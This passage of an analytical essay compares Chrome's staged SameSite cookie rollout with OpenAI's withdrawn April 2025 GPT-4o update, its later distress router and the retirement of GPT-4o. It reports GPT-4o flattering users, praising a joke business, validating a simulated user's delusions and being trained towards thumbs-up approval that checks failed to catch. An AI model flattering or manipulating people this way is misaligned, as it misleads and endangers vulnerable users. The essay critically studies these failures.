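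Google announced the change and published guidance for developers in May 2019, nine months before it planned to start enforcing the change. In August, *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Chen, 2019) proposed showing warnings in Chrome's developer console, where web developers look for errors. Google sent a reminder in October, and *Get Ready for New SameSite=None; Secure Cookie Settings* (Google, 2020) repeated the advice in January. Because of a bug, Chrome versions 78 and 79 showed some console warnings that didn't apply.

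Developers could switch on the new rules in their own browsers to see what broke. Google also made one temporary exception, because some login systems send the visitor back to the original site by submitting a form. Chrome would still send an unlabelled cookie with such a form for two minutes after the site set the cookie.

Chromium's *SameSite Updates* records how the rules reached users.

| Date | Who received the new rules |
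|---|---|
| Early October 2019 | Half the users of Canary and Dev, two early test versions |
| 31 October 2019 | Half the users of Beta as well |
| Week of 17 February 2020 | A limited first group on the stable version |
| 2 and 9 March 2020 | Larger groups on the stable version |
| 3 April 2020 | Nobody on the stable version; half of test users, as before |
| 14 July 2020 | Stable users again, gradually |
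| 11 August 2020 | All stable users on Chrome 80 or later, as they restarted |

Google delayed the Beta test by one version after users and business customers objected. It used the time to add settings that let administrators keep the old rules for particular sites or for all sites.

Chromium's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020) attributes the April withdrawal to the "extraordinary global circumstances due to COVID-19", and Search Engine Journal quotes Google as wanting to keep banking, online groceries, government services and healthcare stable. But in May, Mike West of Google told a standards mailing list that the rules had reached about half of users of Chrome's stable release before Google withdrew them over "some unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time". Veditz's *Re: Cookie-related status updates* (2020) quotes his message and adds that Mozilla, which was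 testing the same change in Firefox, was also tracking sites that broke.

The Daily Swig's *Browser developer intends to renew its privacy efforts over the summer* reports that Google had predicted a "very modest amount" of breakage. Even a small share of broken sites can matter a great deal if people need one of them to order food during a lockdown. Google had still missed some of the problems after nine months of warnings and four months of tests on half of its early users.

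This rollback worked much better than CrowdStrike's. Cookie enforcement had its own switch, so Google could turn it off without removing Chrome 80, and sites that the new rules had broken could work again. Sites that had already added the new labels didn't need to remove them. The main drawback was that users of Chrome's stable version went more than three months without the extra protection against forged requests.

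Google gave notice before restarting enforcement, too. On 28 May, Chromium (2020) announced that enforcement would resume on 14 July, the release date of Chrome 84. The change also applied to versions 80, 81 and 83, so a browser could start treating cookies differently without a new version number. During the rollout, the same site could behave differently for two people with the same version of Chrome, and a web developer couldn't tell from the version alone which rules a visitor had. Chromium published the dates but mostly described the groups in general terms such as "a fraction" of users.

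Organisations that weren't ready could keep the old rules until at least July 2021.

### Fixing a fault and changing behaviour

Advance notice would have done little to prevent the CrowdStrike outage. The company meant to add a rule about malicious named pipes, and announcing it would not have warned customers that their computers were about to crash. Customers needed CrowdStrike to test the rule in the sensor itself and try it on a few machines first.

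Unlike the CrowdStrike update, Chrome's cookie change worked as Google intended, but it still broke websites. Their developers had relied on a default that browsers had used for years, which wasn't necessarily a mistake. Google couldn't find every affected site by testing its own code, and it couldn't repair them because the code that needed changing was on other people's servers. So developers needed a warning, a way to test their sites and time to make changes. The staged rollout then helped to find sites whose developers had missed or misunderstood the warning.

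A fix for a use-after-free bug rarely needs any of this, because no properly written page depends on the bug. If an update deliberately changes something that other people use, testing and a staged release aren't enough, even when the change improves security.

Chatbot users also depend on how a model behaves. A company may have written its instructions around the way a model answers, and a person may be used to its manner. Neither has an equivalent of the "none" cookie label to preserve the behaviour they need while the rest of the model changes.

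An urgent danger can justify less notice, as it did when browser makers disabled `SharedArrayBuffer` within days of the Spectre announcement. Forged requests were an old problem, and websites had other defences against them, so Google could take fifteen months over the cookie change.

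## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had not foreseen this effect, whereas Google knew what its cookie change would do, though it missed some of the websites the change broke. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company built and tested the update and released it despite some testers' doubts.

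An AI model shows *sycophancy* when it tends to seek people's approval at the expense of giving them a good answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, making the answers look better without improving them. Flattery is the most obvious form, but OpenAI found that the April model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

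VentureBeat (2025) reported that when a Reddit user described a joke business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. In another example, a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust.

### How OpenAI built the update

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in a single model.

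Training began with a base model, which had learned from a large amount of text but had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers to prompts. OpenAI rated each answer with several *reward signals*, and training made highly rated answers more likely. The signals measured, for example, whether an answer was correct, whether it followed the Model Spec and whether users liked it. OpenAI also decided how much each signal counted, so the model's behaviour depended on the balance between them.

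The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

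An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer three points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer two points higher. If OpenAI adds only one of the new signals, the candid answer still scores one point higher overall, but if it adds both, the flattering answer scores one point higher and training pushes the model towards flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

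The real update was more complicated than this. OpenAI named only one new reward signal and did not publish its weight. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and gave a more definite explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a republished version of that investigation, reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

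OpenAI similarly said in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up usually records what someone thinks of an answer just after reading it. If the answer encourages them to leave a job, they can't yet know whether that was good advice.

CrowdStrike could trace its outage to a mismatch between a rule and the code that applied it. OpenAI had no comparable line of code to correct, because the fault came from the balance of the whole training process.

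### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI checked each new model in four main ways before releasing it.

OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The April model's results generally looked good. But no test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

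OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. Someone who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan is not malicious, and a flattering answer is most likely to harm the person who asked. OpenAI did test answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases.

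Staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Employees gave the Times a different account. They said Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had objected to a version known internally as HH, which it thought was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If these accounts are right, some staff had identified the fault before the release, and OpenAI's main failure was in how it weighed their judgement.

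The last check was an *A/B test*, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI trusted these figures over its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, also considered this the biggest mistake.

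The A/B test had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used them to judge whether the training had worked, so flattery could raise the score both times. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have shown whether the model deserved it.

### How much a small trial can reveal

Harms that affect very few users pose a different problem. OpenAI has not published the size of its A/B test, so these figures are illustrative. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a trial on 1% of them would reach 5 million people. If each had one conversation, and a serious harm occurred once in every 100,000 conversations, the trial would produce 50 cases.

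None of the 50 cases produces a crash report or is as obvious as a computer that won't start. Someone who was talked into a bad decision by a chatbot may be pleased with the conversation and press thumbs-up. Even if all 50 people pressed thumbs-down, the share of negative ratings would rise by only 0.001 percentage points, far too little to notice.

OpenAI could search for the cases directly, but they would be hard to find. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 300,000. An automated grader could read all 5 million conversations, but if it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms along with the 50 real cases. OpenAI would also have to decide to search for such cases. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its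 investigators searched for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

Releasing the same model to all 500 million users would produce 5,000 cases, again at one conversation each.

The flattery itself was much more common than this, since users complained about it almost immediately. Grading a few hundred ordinary conversations for sycophancy would probably have revealed it.

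### The release and the rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
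| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI finished the rollback, first for free users and later for paying ones |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its longer account |

After the A/B test, OpenAI expanded the update from a small group to everyone in about a day, whereas Google spent months extending its new cookie rules to more people. A slower release would have limited how many people got the flattering model, and OpenAI might well have noticed the complaints before releasing it to everyone.

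OpenAI announced the update publicly but did not warn users that the model was now more likely to agree with them. Its release note of 25 April mentioned "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI published no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify.

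Changing the system prompt was the quickest remedy, but it helped only partly. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who argued that sycophancy learned in training becomes part of the model's weights, so prompting alone can't easily remove it. VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, similarly told Reddit users that she considered system prompts too blunt a tool for something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully.

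OpenAI therefore restored an earlier set of weights. It did this gradually, over about 24 hours, to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

### What central hosting made possible

The withdrawal was fast by the standards of installed software. CrowdStrike's customers had needed days to repair their machines. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own computers, so restoring the old model there restored it for everyone.

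The withdrawal of the April update is a good argument for letting AI developers update quickly, because they can't predict every effect of a change. OpenAI completed the rollback five days after starting the release. It then published an unusually detailed explanation, which Willison compared to a good report on a service outage. The rollback of o4-mini in June 2025 is further evidence, because automated monitoring detected that fault without a public outcry.

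But a fast fix helps only after someone notices the problem, and the April model's sycophancy was easy to notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risks, wrote on X that people were discussing sycophancy because GPT-4o was so bad at being sycophantic. He expected future models to flatter people in ways that were harder to detect. Central hosting would then spread the fault just as widely, and the developer might see no reason to reverse it.

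### What the rollback could not undo

Restoring the earlier model could not undo any decision a user had already made on ChatGPT's encouragement, such as investing money or ending a relationship. OpenAI's account describes no attempt to find or contact people who might have acted on bad answers. A chatbot's replies also depend on earlier messages in the conversation, so the restored model could continue in the same direction if a chat was already full of the withdrawn model's praise.

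The version that OpenAI restored had problems too. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes Altman saying that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. According to the Times, these included the late March version, known internally as GG, which OpenAI restored. OpenAI described GG as more balanced than the April version, but it could have been more balanced and still too sycophantic.

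OpenAI could have restored a version older than GG, but GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it, and the company did not want to lose those gains. A model's manner and its abilities come from the same weights, so OpenAI could not simply restore an older personality and keep the newer coding skills. Google, by contrast, could turn off its cookie rules separately.

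Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The investigation covers a much longer period than the few days the April update was in use, so these figures don't measure the harm the update caused. They do show why restoring the previous version was not enough to make ChatGPT safe for everyone, a problem that later safety changes addressed.

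### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including problems with a model's personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to its testers' judgement, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain the known limitations of each one.

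The sycophancy tests followed within months. OpenAI reports in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also graded a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% in answers to free users and 75% in answers to paying users.

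OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy in its A/B tests, which it had not done in April. The results are still somewhat hard to interpret. A model trained to do well on a sycophancy score should do well on similar tests, but it may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader recognises, while keeping subtler forms. The sample of real conversations reduces one source of doubt, because OpenAI didn't choose those prompts to suit the test.

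When users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI made it warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy but gave no figures. The April update had lacked this kind of check.

There is less public evidence for later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) includes no sycophancy score in its safety results. It does include tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model. These tests measure the serious harms more directly than a test for flattery does. OpenAI also reviewed safety during its online experiments and found no increase in undesirable responses in those areas. The company may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't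 tell from this card whether ChatGPT has become more flattering since GPT-5.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would now block a release because of a model's bad personality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these tests for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they give little indication of how the company would handle another model like HH.

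OpenAI has become better at announcing small updates since the rollback. In August 2024, it introduced a change to GPT-4o with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it did not yet know how to describe changes in behaviour precisely. That November, it said only that it had updated GPT-4o mini and which users the update was for. Its notes have since covered changes as minor as a May 2025 edit to GPT-4o's instructions that helped it call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In 2026, it reported changes to the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant in February, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

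These notes still mostly describe improvements. OpenAI had promised to list known behavioural limitations, but none of the three 2026 notes does so. The February note describes the new tone as "more measured and grounded", which is about as uninformative as the note for the sycophantic update. The model release notes have no entry for the change that made GPT-5 warmer.

### Testing on ordinary conversations

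OpenAI had also promised better offline tests. In 2026 it described a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying information, and has a new model replace the old model's next reply. It then uses automated graders to estimate how often the new model misbehaves. Since the conversations are a random sample of ordinary use, the method could be good at detecting a common fault such as flattery, as long as OpenAI has a grader for it.

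Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. When a kind of forbidden content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

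It was less successful at predicting exact rates for GPT-5.4. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst prediction was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to reduce.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The harm in the earlier illustration occurred once in 100,000 conversations. If conversations average more than two replies, and a harmful conversation contains only one harmful reply, that harm is too rare for the simulation to measure. The simulation also replaces only one reply at a time, so it can't follow someone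 who returns to ChatGPT every day and becomes more convinced of a delusion each time.

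## Safety changes for ChatGPT users in distress, and the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Sam Altman put the number of weekly users at 800 million that October, so this would be about 1.2 million people. The paper also estimates that about 0.07%, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

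These numbers are a strong reason to update chatbots centrally. Someone in a manic episode is unlikely to look for and install a safer version of a chatbot. In autumn 2025 OpenAI made two changes for people in distress, and neither required users to do anything. But some users did not want to be moved to a safer model, especially those who had grown attached to GPT-4o.

### A router first, then a retrained model

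On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that its router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking. It would do this whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

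By late September OpenAI was testing this system, which chooses a model for each message. Suppose someone has chosen GPT-4o to help with a poem and mentions that they no longer want to be alive. GPT-5 or a reasoning model may answer that message, and GPT-4o may answer again when the conversation returns to the poem.

On 3 October OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, trained to recognise distress, de-escalate conversations and point people to crisis services. OpenAI judged that it handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and faster, so the router began using it for these conversations unless the user had chosen a reasoning model.

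Retraining GPT-5 did not by itself help people who had chosen GPT-4o. The router could send their messages to another model without any change to GPT-4o's weights, but only if it detected their distress.

### How clinicians defined a good answer

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the answers it did and did not want. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped over several months. Some wrote ideal answers for the model to learn from, while others rated answers from different models or commented on the approach.

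In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and putting thoughts into their head. The new model acknowledges their fear but tells them clearly that no aircraft can insert thoughts, then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. In another example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model replies warmly that it is there to add to the good things people give them, and asks what makes conversations with AI feel easier.

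This goal is much more specific than making a model "more conversational". OpenAI also extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section on respecting users' real-world ties. It published those revisions on 27 October, more than three weeks after the retrained model began reaching users.

### What the reductions measure

OpenAI reported results from real use, from clinicians and from automated tests.

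| Area | Fewer undesired answers in real use, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Fewer undesired answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The automated scores show the largest improvement but are also the easiest to misread. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The August version was therefore bound to score badly, and almost any new version would have improved on some of those cases. OpenAI also used the same taxonomies to train the model and to grade it.

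The clinicians' ratings are better evidence. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations and found fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o in all three areas. But OpenAI gives only the percentage reductions, not the rates behind them. A 39% reduction could mean that undesired answers fell from 50 in 100 to about 30, or from 5 in 100 to about 3.

Clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the answers were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were roughly midway between guessing and full agreement. Engineers rarely disagree about whether a memory error is a fault, but a psychiatrist and a family doctor might reasonably disagree about whether to mention a crisis line in the first reply or listen for longer.

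All of these figures measure the text of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI did not report whether people called the crisis line, felt better or stopped using ChatGPT because they found it patronising. It also gave no figure for how often the model treated ordinary sadness as an emergency.

The retraining had few visible side effects. The October version scored higher than the August one in 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content, and slightly lower on extremism (0.925 compared with 0.933). Accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%. OpenAI doesn't explain these losses, which are small compared with the gains on mental health.

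### One model name, two opposite results

Outside researchers came across a large change in GPT-5 at about this time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT's models respond to a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user, with instructions to be trusting and easily led. One conversation opens with a person who has slept for two hours and believes the lifts in their building are responding to their thoughts.

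The team used 14 opening messages and ran each conversation for 20 turns. Graders looked for four helpful behaviours in ChatGPT's replies: pushing back, calming things down, changing to a safer subject and suggesting outside help. They also looked for sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues ran these conversations through the API with `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias for the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT was using. They compared the results with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark they had adapted, which had used the same alias and the same 14 openings. Harmful behaviour had outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviour was well ahead by October.

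GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. Two research assistants also graded the October conversations, and their scores averaged 5.05 per turn for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of about 2.6 to one. The direction of the October result therefore holds with human graders, but its size depends on the grader.

The reversal probably reflects a real change in the model. GPT-4o's results through the API were about the same in both months, which suggests that the testing procedure had not changed much. OpenAI's distress update is the obvious explanation, since it began to roll out on 3 October, but Kirgis and colleagues did not establish the cause. They also used only 14 conversations per model each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that neither this study nor several similar ones state how small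 a change they could reliably detect. That omission matters less for a reversal this large than for a shift of a few percentage points.

If the distress update caused the change, this is independent support for OpenAI's claim that the update worked. But by October the August results no longer described the model, and its name gave no sign of the change. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that efforts to test models for safety are "practically for naught" when the product can change so much the next day. That goes too far, because a dated test still describes the model as it was on that date. Their result does mean that somebody has to repeat the test after each update.

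### Switching models without a visible notice

Users noticed the router before OpenAI had explained it in detail. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replying to their complaints in late September. Turley confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system and said it switched models only temporarily, for individual messages. He compared it to the existing practice of sending harder questions to reasoning models, and promised that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked".

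OpenAI had announced its plan for the router 25 days earlier, but a post on a company website is easy to miss, and users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask about one. Anthropic's app, by contrast, is meant to show when a safety classifier has moved a request to another model.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the social network X, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. About 8% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved. People often complained that it had become more rigid or less capable. A further 15% were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

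These posts come from committed protesters, who wrote almost ten each on average, so they don't show what most users thought. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to classify them. The posts are still a useful record of the objections.

Some of the people who objected were probably not in distress. When signs of distress are rare, a router can flag more messages wrongly than correctly. OpenAI estimates that 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a router caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it would switch models for about 11 messages without such signs for every message it flagged correctly. OpenAI hasn't published the router's real error rates.

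A false alarm like this annoys someone using ChatGPT to write a sad scene in a novel. It could be worse for someone confiding in GPT-4o, because the tone would change just after they had said something personal.

### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

The argument about routing was part of a longer dispute over GPT-4o. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it the default, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests began within hours. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

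In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it, often for work; some did both. One person, who had named their companion, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who ran a creative business, called the sudden loss of GPT-4o a huge blow.

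Many users also resented having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%), but as far as Lai could tell, they were no more likely to use the language of grief. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by leaving the old model available for a while, even if people would still have mourned it. The evidence is limited because all of these posts came from only 381 accounts.

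Protesters often described the newer models as cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested that complaint with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. They scored the answers for empathy on a ten-point scale and found almost no difference between GPT-4o (8.73) and GPT-5-mini (8.83). GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis (9.20, compared with 8.41). In a scenario about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o's crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini also more often gave advice that should have come from a professional, especially to someone having panic attacks.

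These results don't show that the protesters were mistaken. Keeman and Keeman used their own automated scoring tool, and they tested a small model through the API instead of the one that replaced GPT-4o in the app. A reply can also meet a clinical definition of empathy and still feel wrong to someone who has talked to a different model every day for a year.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, without giving safety as a reason. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the warmth. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but OpenAI acknowledged that losing it would frustrate some people.

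The 0.1% figure understates the share of people still using GPT-4o among those who had a choice. Free users could not select it, and subscribers had to pick it over a newer default. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users could easily be hundreds of thousands of people.

Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Individuals could in principle use the model through the API, where OpenAI had announced no changes "at this time". But Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API alias for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The newest fixed snapshot still available dated from November 2024, so it lacked the later updates that many users were familiar with.

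Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, above its August level. After six extra months with GPT-4o, its remaining users still had not accepted losing it, although people who were willing to switch models had probably already done so.

### What happened when Replika changed

Research on another chatbot, Replika, better shows the distress that a sudden change can cause. Replika gives each user an AI companion, which many treat as a friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. Without warning users, Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject".

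*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts in Reddit communities about Replika from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 after. Posts containing terms related to mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). No similar increase in negative posts appeared in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal probably caused the increase.

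The number of people who were seriously harmed is much less clear. Sixty-three posts is a small number, and a phrase search picks up some posts that aren't about the writer's own health. When the team read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly described such struggles, and 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. People who post in a forum about their AI companion may also be more attached to it than most users.

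On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. To test whether such an offer helps, De Freitas and colleagues then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a 100-point scale. The average was 51 when the update made the companion cold and distant, and 39 when the company also let people go back.

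An option to go back therefore helped only partly. When the imagined update changed nothing, mentioning the option raised the average from 8 to 16, perhaps because people suspected a hidden change. In another experiment, an update that made the companion better at understanding language raised the average from 14 to 21. These losses were imagined and may differ from real ones, but the results suggest that a developer can upset attached users with a change it considers a pure improvement.

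### Whether users should be able to refuse

The case against an opt-out is that the people who most need a safety change may be the most likely to refuse it. Someone who believes that GPT-4o has confirmed their special mission has a strong reason to keep it and reject a model that disagrees. That choice could matter a great deal. When Kirgis and colleagues tested both models in the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o scored 7.40 per turn for harmful behaviour and GPT-5 scored 2.26. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and then less often, whereas GPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation went on.

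GPT-5 still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn. GPT-4o without routing may have been worse than its score in the app suggests. It scored 12.70 for harmful behaviour through the API, where Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the router was active. They list several other possible reasons for the gap between the API and app scores, so routing may explain only part of it. Nobody has published data on which users would opt out, so the claim that they would be the ones at greatest risk is plausible but untested.

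Preventing harm to other people is a good reason for automatic browser updates, but a weak one for these chatbot changes. A chatbot that feeds a delusion mainly harms the person using it, and adults are usually free to take risks with their own wellbeing. The better justification is that psychosis, mania and suicidal crises can impair the judgement a person needs to decide whether to take those risks. This supports changing how a model responds in a crisis much more than it supports changing how the model talks to everyone else or removing it altogether.

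The argument for letting users opt out is that the change itself can harm them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. An older model that encourages dependence may be most dangerous for these people, but they are also likely to suffer most when it is withdrawn, so a developer can't protect them just by updating quickly or by leaving the old model in place.

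The router was a reasonable compromise, though OpenAI didn't present it as one. Subscribers could keep GPT-4o for most messages while a safer model answered the ones that seemed dangerous. OpenAI could have made this fairer by labeling each switched answer with the name of the model that wrote it, without diagnosing the user. Labels would have added little to the risk that people learn which words trigger a switch and avoid them, hiding their distress from the router, because users had already noticed the switches from the change in tone.

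Retiring GPT-4o was less urgent than the safety changes. OpenAI gave users no notice in August 2025 and 15 days' notice in 2026, whereas Google had told web developers about its new cookie rules nine months before it planned to enforce them. Keeping an old model running costs money, and if the model is less safe, each extra month also puts users at risk. Yet when OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would retire its reasoning model o3 from ChatGPT, it allowed 90 days. GPT-4o users had at least as strong a claim to that much time, and the router could have kept running to protect those in crisis.

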